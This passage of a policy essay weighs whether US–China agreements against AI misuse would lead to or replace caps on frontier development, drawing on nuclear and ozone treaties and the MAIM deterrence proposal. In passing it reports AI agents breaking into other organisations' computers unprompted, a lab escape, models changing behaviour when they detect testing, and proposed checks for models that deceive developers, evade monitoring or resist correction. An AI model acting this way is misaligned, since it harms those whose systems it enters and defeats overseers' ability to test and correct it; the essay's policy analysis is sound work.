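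The compact directly addresses loss of control, but a cap on development is not among those four subjects. Independent checks would go further than anything the United States and China have announced. How much further depends on who does the checking and whether they can examine government laboratories. The proposal was less than a week old in early December. Britain is asking other countries to endorse human control before it has passed a dedicated AI law of its own. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that Burnham also indicated that international principles should come before such a law, which a parliamentary committee had requested in September.

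The compact is a proposal, so it shows only what Britain thinks others might sign. Britain also has less to lose than the United States or China. If it still started with principles, it may have judged that Washington and Beijing would reject anything stronger.

### Other explanations for the same record

The order in which the talks took up these subjects may reflect events more than states' underlying interests. In May governments were worried about criminals using Mythos, so Bessent talked about non-state actors. By September AI agents had broken into other organisations' computers without anyone telling them to, and the talks turned to incidents. If the July escape had come before the Mythos release, the talks might have taken up loss of control first.

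The record also covers only seven months and one American administration. *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026) notes that Trump has repeatedly dismissed the idea that AI threatens humanity. A president who took the danger seriously might have proposed a limit. The talks therefore cannot show how much of the reluctance to accept a limit is general among states and how much reflects the views of the people in office. They also cannot show how countries other than the two leading powers would respond to a cap.

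The two governments may also have agreed on more in private than they have announced, or on less than Bessent suggested. In Shenzhen they agreed to draw up an action plan for their relationship, and Trump and Xi plan to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. If the two governments publish a definition of the incidents each must report, other governments can at least judge whether a known incident should have led to a warning.

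## Whether misuse agreements lead to development limits or replace them

An agreement between the United States and China against misuse could make a cap on frontier training more likely or less likely. According to the stepping-stone argument, officials who had worked together against terrorists and criminals could use the same contacts, tests and records for a cap. The substitution argument is that both governments would tell the public they had dealt with the dangers of AI, and pressure for a cap would fade.

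Some opponents of limits also believe the stepping-stone argument. R Street's *AI Dialogue with China*, published just before the May summit, welcomes talks but advises the United States not to sign anything, because productive dialogues "can drift into binding constraints" that hurt whichever side honours them.

### What could carry over to a cap

Five things that a misuse agreement might create could be useful later, though only some of them would suit a cap as they stand:

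| Tool | Purpose in a misuse agreement | Could it serve a development limit? |
|---|---|---|
| **Working contacts** | Exchanging warnings about attempted misuse | Unchanged |
| **Shared tests** | Finding out whether a model helps a novice make a pathogen | With additions: tests for deception and resistance to correction, including on unreleased models |
| **Secured weights** | Stopping criminals from stealing a model | Unchanged against theft, but they do not restrain the owner |
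| **Chip records** | Identifying who buys or rents large amounts of computing power | With additions: government clusters, and checks on what the chips compute |
| **Habit of compliance** | Practice in policing private actors | Not at all, unless the agreement also binds state laboratories |

Contacts between governments help only if the right people meet. MacCarthy and Schonander note that the United States sent technical experts to the Geneva talks of May 2024, while China sent political and foreign policy officials, and the discussion turned to politics and trade. Regular work on misuse could bring together the engineers and regulators who would also be needed for a cap on frontier development.

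Unofficial talks already cover both misuse and the risks of frontier development. Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.*, report that the Tsinghua–Brookings dialogue has met 14 times since October 2019 and produced three reports on terminology. Xiao adds that American and Chinese experts have discussed cyber threats, biological threats and loss of control in such dialogues. Neither government has proposed a cap on development after nearly seven years of these talks, so the talks are not enough to produce one.

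Misuse tests are harder to adapt to loss of control. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) notes that frontier systems can often detect when they are being tested and sometimes change their behaviour. In a misuse test, the tester can partly get around this by posing as an ordinary customer. It is a much bigger problem in a test for loss of control, which is meant to show how a model behaves when it detects no oversight.

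The usefulness of chip records for limiting frontier development depends on who designs the records. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that a chip register could help the major powers limit concentrations of computing power elsewhere. A register built for that purpose might omit the American and Chinese government clusters that a development cap would most need to cover.

Resolution 1540 gives little support to the idea that compliance becomes a habit and spreads. After more than 22 years, the 1540 Committee still has no power to inspect. A government that prosecutes smugglers gets practice in controlling other people but not in giving up something it wants for itself.

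### How a first agreement could block a second

After an alarming accident, politicians briefly want to be seen acting. A misuse agreement is quicker to negotiate than a cap and requires the leading states to give up less, so it is the obvious thing to offer. Once they have signed it, officials have a reason to say that the system works, and campaigners for a cap have to explain why an agreement on AI safety leaves out the danger that worries them most.

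Zheng Lefeng's case for misuse talks also depends partly on a promise that the talks will not limit either country's AI development. If an American or Chinese official later tried to use the same talks to negotiate a cap on development, that would confirm the suspicions the promise was meant to remove. In a smaller example, MacCarthy and Schonander expect that if the United States used risk talks to press China to restrict open-weight models, China would see this as a backdoor attempt to hold back its industry.

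A first agreement might also make the current ranking of states permanent. Salib (2026) argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will not accept a deal on the pace of development that leaves it permanently in second place. A misuse agreement that restricted chips and model weights could similarly keep states behind, even if it didn't mention pace. Countries with no frontier laboratories might then see every later safety proposal as another attempt to deny them technology. Emery-Xu and colleagues acknowledge this danger in the starting point they prefer, which would divide the world into "haves" and "have-nots".

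The importance of the substitution argument depends on how likely a cap would be without a misuse agreement. Suppose a misuse agreement would prevent 1 unit of harm and a cap would prevent 20. The agreement then does more harm than good only if it lowers the chance of a cap by more than 5 percentage points, which is impossible if that chance was 3% to begin with. No cap is under negotiation, so the risk of substitution in 2026 is probably small. It would grow if an accident much worse than July's made a cap politically possible, because governments could then choose a misuse agreement as an easier response.

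### Three treaties that promised a next step

#### The Partial Test Ban Treaty

In August 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, in space and under water. They had been negotiating a full ban, but underground explosions were hard to tell from earthquakes, and the two superpowers could not agree on inspections. The United States had lowered its demand to seven a year, but the Soviet Union would not accept more than three. The three countries left underground tests out of the treaty and stated in its preamble that they sought to end all testing.

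Fallout had been the main cause of public anger, since scientists were finding radioactive strontium in milk and in children's teeth. When the three countries moved their tests underground, most of the fallout and most of the protests stopped. To win over the Senate, President Kennedy had promised a vigorous underground programme, and the United States carried out more tests after the treaty than before it. A full ban opened for signature only in 1996. It is still not in force, because all 44 named countries must ratify it and several, including the United States and China, have not.

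This is the best case for the substitution argument, but it isn't conclusive. The dispute over inspections was already blocking a full ban before governments settled for a partial one. If they had held out for a full ban, they might have kept testing in the open air.

#### The Vienna Convention and the Montreal Protocol

Members of the Vienna Convention of March 1985 promised to cooperate on research into the ozone layer and to take appropriate measures, but they did not have to cut any chemical. The conference that adopted the convention also passed a resolution asking for further negotiations on chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then used in refrigerators and spray cans, with the aim of adopting a protocol in 1987.

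Two months later, British scientists reported a severe seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica. In September 1987, on schedule, governments adopted the Montreal Protocol, which called for halving CFC consumption by the end of the century. Scientists had not yet firmly established that CFCs caused the Antarctic hole. In 1990 the members decided to phase out the main CFCs by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the deadline up to 1996 for rich countries.

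#### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

Article VI of the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires all members to pursue negotiations in good faith on ending the arms race and on nuclear disarmament, but it sets no deadline or numerical targets.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty's original 25-year term turned out to be more useful to countries without nuclear weapons than Article VI, its disarmament clause. In 1995, when members had to decide whether to extend the treaty, these countries obtained a commitment to finish negotiating a full test ban by 1996, and negotiators met that deadline. But the members also extended the treaty indefinitely, so the countries without nuclear weapons could not use its expiry to bargain again.

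The world's nuclear stockpile has fallen from about 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s to roughly 12,000. Most of that reduction came from agreements between Washington and Moscow and from the end of the Cold War, but the Non-Proliferation Treaty may have helped. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that without it, the two countries might have wanted more warheads because they would have faced more nuclear-armed opponents. Progress has since stopped. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) reports that the US-Russian New START treaty expired in February 2026 without a successor, and that the Non-Proliferation Treaty's review conference that year ended without consensus.

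### Why the ozone agreements deepened

The most important difference was probably how much governments and companies still wanted what they were limiting. Chemical companies expected to sell substitutes for CFCs, and DuPont, the largest producer, came out in favour of international limits in 1986. The superpowers cut warheads for a similar reason. Emery-Xu and colleagues point out that once each superpower could retaliate after any attack, an extra warhead added little. But weapons designers still wanted underground tests to develop new warheads, and nobody had an equally good replacement.

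The two first steps also affected public pressure differently. The Partial Test Ban removed the harm that people could see, while the Vienna Convention left the ozone problem untouched, and new measurements made it look worse. The treaty that did more immediate good therefore gave the public less reason to push for further limits. A misuse agreement that worked would be more like the test ban, because it would reduce attacks by criminals and terrorists, the AI danger that voters understand most easily.

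Procedure mattered too. All three texts expressed an intention to go further, but the ozone negotiators had a target date and a working group. The Montreal Protocol then required members to review its controls at least every four years in light of new science. Members could vote by a two-thirds majority to tighten the cuts on chemicals already covered, and the decision bound every member without new ratification. In 1990 they also set up a fund to pay poorer countries' costs, which gave those countries less reason to see the ban as a way of keeping refrigerators from them.

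The ozone sequence is still an imperfect model for moving from a misuse agreement to a cap on development, because the Vienna Convention, though weak, addressed the same problem as the later Montreal Protocol. A misuse agreement would be firmer but would address a different problem from a cap, and success against terrorists would not bring governments any closer to agreeing that their own laboratories were dangerous. The US–China incident channel, or a statement on human control like the one Britain has proposed, resembles the Vienna Convention more closely because it already concerns what states and their developers do.

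### What experts would do first

MacCarthy and Schonander want regular exchanges between American and Chinese technical experts. Each side would explain how it tests AI models and reduces risks, and neither would make its own measures conditional on the other's. MacCarthy and Schonander see the 2024 statement on human control of nuclear weapons as an example to follow. In their account, the two governments negotiated the timing and context of the announcement, but each had its own reasons for the policy.

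They allow that red lines and restrictions on releasing models might enter the talks eventually, after trust gradually returns, but they say the two governments should not aim for a binding treaty or even shared norms. This approach suits rules against misuse, since a government often gains by blocking terrorists whatever its rival does. It would work badly for a cap on development, because a government that would hold back only if its rival did needs the kind of mutual commitment they exclude.

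Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, who worked on US–China AI policy in the Biden administration, would go further. MacCarthy and Schonander quote him as seeking agreements that would constrain China's AI development and put "modest constraints on U.S. AI capabilities". He did not expect Beijing to negotiate in good faith at the May summit, and wanted a narrow dialogue with maximum pressure through export controls to change Beijing's calculations. Salib likewise wants the United States to be ready to threaten China with trade restrictions to get a mutual deal. Pressure might make a deal more attractive to China, but it would also support the view there that safety is a pretext for containment.

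In a reply to Chan, Qi Haotian recommends "incremental and modular" steps. The two countries might begin by adopting similar safeguards for chemical and biological outputs, holding limited exchanges between regulators and working through scenarios in unofficial talks. Each step would be useful alone and would let them test their assumptions without much political exposure. But because each step is useful alone, a government can easily stop after the ones it likes and still keep their benefits.

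Sun Chenghao would start from the nuclear statement instead. China and the United States could ask Britain, France and Russia to adopt the same principle, then extend it to other strategic weapons. This sequence begins with limits on states' own conduct, so states would not have to move from policing others to restraining themselves. However, it covers the use of AI in weapons, not the development of stronger models.

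Emery-Xu and colleagues consider non-proliferation a possible foundation for other AI agreements. Their version is broader than a rule against terrorists, since a few leading states would keep the most advanced AI to themselves, agree on norms for using it, and compensate the countries they excluded. The leaders would accept this more easily than a cap on development because it protects their position. Cheating would also matter less, because the tenth country to get a technology changes the balance of power less than the first.

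They think a foundation of this kind, which keeps the number of builders small, could be enough if developers learn to control a certain class of AI systems and have little to gain from building anything beyond it. If there is always an incentive to accept more danger for a stronger system, it would only delay a disaster. They conclude that it is too early to tell which case applies. Scher and colleagues assume the more pessimistic one, and their draft treaty includes a staged plan for moving from today's situation to the full prohibition.

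### Deterrence as a substitute for agreed limits

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) offers the most explicit alternative to this sequence. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time. They would deny dangerous AI to terrorists by tracking advanced chips and protecting model weights. They would rely on threats between states, and they dismiss a treaty moratorium as too weak to restrain anyone.

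They call the threat Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). A state that saw a rival trying to build superintelligence would sabotage the project, first covertly, then by open cyberattack, and as a last resort by bombing its data centres. Because each state would expect this response, neither would try to build it. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) places the main red line at fully autonomous AI research, in which AI systems design their successors without people. Since AI already does a growing share of research at the leading laboratories, rivals may find it hard to tell when a project has crossed that line.

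Critics doubt the threat for several reasons:

- **It may not be credible.** Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over apparently harmless computing. They accept that a government might take the risk if it could see that a rival's AI was rapidly improving itself.
- **Rivals may not see enough.** Jason Ross Arnold, in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), argues that states would struggle to observe each other's progress reliably. David Abecassis, one of the people behind the draft treaty, warns that the decisive stage might take only days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections put it at months or years.
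- **Giving in may cost as much as being attacked.** Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr observe that a state loses its AI programme either way, so it might as well continue. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that defending the project against sabotage would still slow it down. The objection also overlooks the data centres, which a state that stopped in time could keep for ordinary business.
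- **Sabotage may stop working.** *Against racing to AGI* (2025), by two of Rendall's co-authors, warns that if laboratories became resistant to covert sabotage and cyberattacks, only missile strikes would be left, and the situation would be dangerously unstable.

The two halves of the strategy also conflict. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) point out that security must be strong enough to stop non-state actors from stealing a model but weak enough for rival states to watch and sabotage the project. Better security against theft could therefore weaken deterrence. They rate the risk of war as high under mutual sabotage and low under a coordinated halt, though they work for the institute that drafted the treaty for such a halt.

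Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that deterrence could still help lead to limits on development. They argue that wary rivals would not accept a voluntary halt without a way to detect and stop violations, and that threats of sabotage would give them a reason to build inspection systems. This is plausible for governments that already fear each other's projects. But a state that expected sabotage would also have a strong reason to hide its data centres, which would make later inspections harder.

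Other researchers want to make it less dangerous for a state to fall behind in AI development. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes making the United States resilient enough to deter AI-fuelled conflict without disrupting its own progress. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* combines resilience with mutual restraint and assurance. Resilience needs no agreement, so a government could treat it as a replacement for a cap on development. It could also make a cap easier to accept, because a state that expects to survive a rival's lead has less to fear if that rival cheats.

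### Clauses that could make the next step more likely

No clause can make a government want a cap. Negotiators can, however, write a misuse agreement so that it prepares for one and does not let the subject disappear:

1. **A date for further talks.** The agreement would name a working group on loss of control and the year in which it must present a draft. The ozone negotiators did this in 1985. A general promise of good faith, as in Article VI, is much easier to put off.
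2. **A scheduled joint assessment.** American and Chinese experts would report every year on whether frontier models deceive their developers, evade monitoring or resist correction. If they found agreed warning signs, ministers would have to meet within, say, 60 days. A duty to meet is weak, but governments are more likely to sign it than an automatic halt.
3. **Coverage of state laboratories from the start.** Governments would report serious escapes from their own laboratories as well as from companies, and would include state clusters in any chip register, under seal if necessary. This would give them some practice in accepting restraint. It would also make the first agreement harder to conclude.
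4. **Technical limits in an annex.** The parties could add or change a compute threshold without ratifying a new treaty. The United States and China would surely insist that each had to consent, so the annex could not copy the Montreal Protocol's two-thirds vote. It could still spare a later president from having to find 67 votes in the Senate, provided that the Senate had accepted the procedure in the original treaty.
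5. **Benefits that expire.** After five years, members would have to renew privileges such as easier access to chips or shared threat information, and could ask for progress on a cap in return. The duties to stop terrorists would continue. If the whole agreement expired instead, a dispute about frontier training could end cooperation against biological attacks.
6. **Help for countries without frontier laboratories.** A fund could pay for their safeguards and guarantee them access to useful models. They would then have less reason to treat a later cap as denial, though they might also become content with the first agreement and stop pressing the leaders for more.

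The United States and China could adopt the first two clauses without giving up any computing power or admitting inspectors. The clause on state laboratories would be a better test of their intentions, because a government that refused to report its own accidents would be very unlikely to accept a cap on its training.
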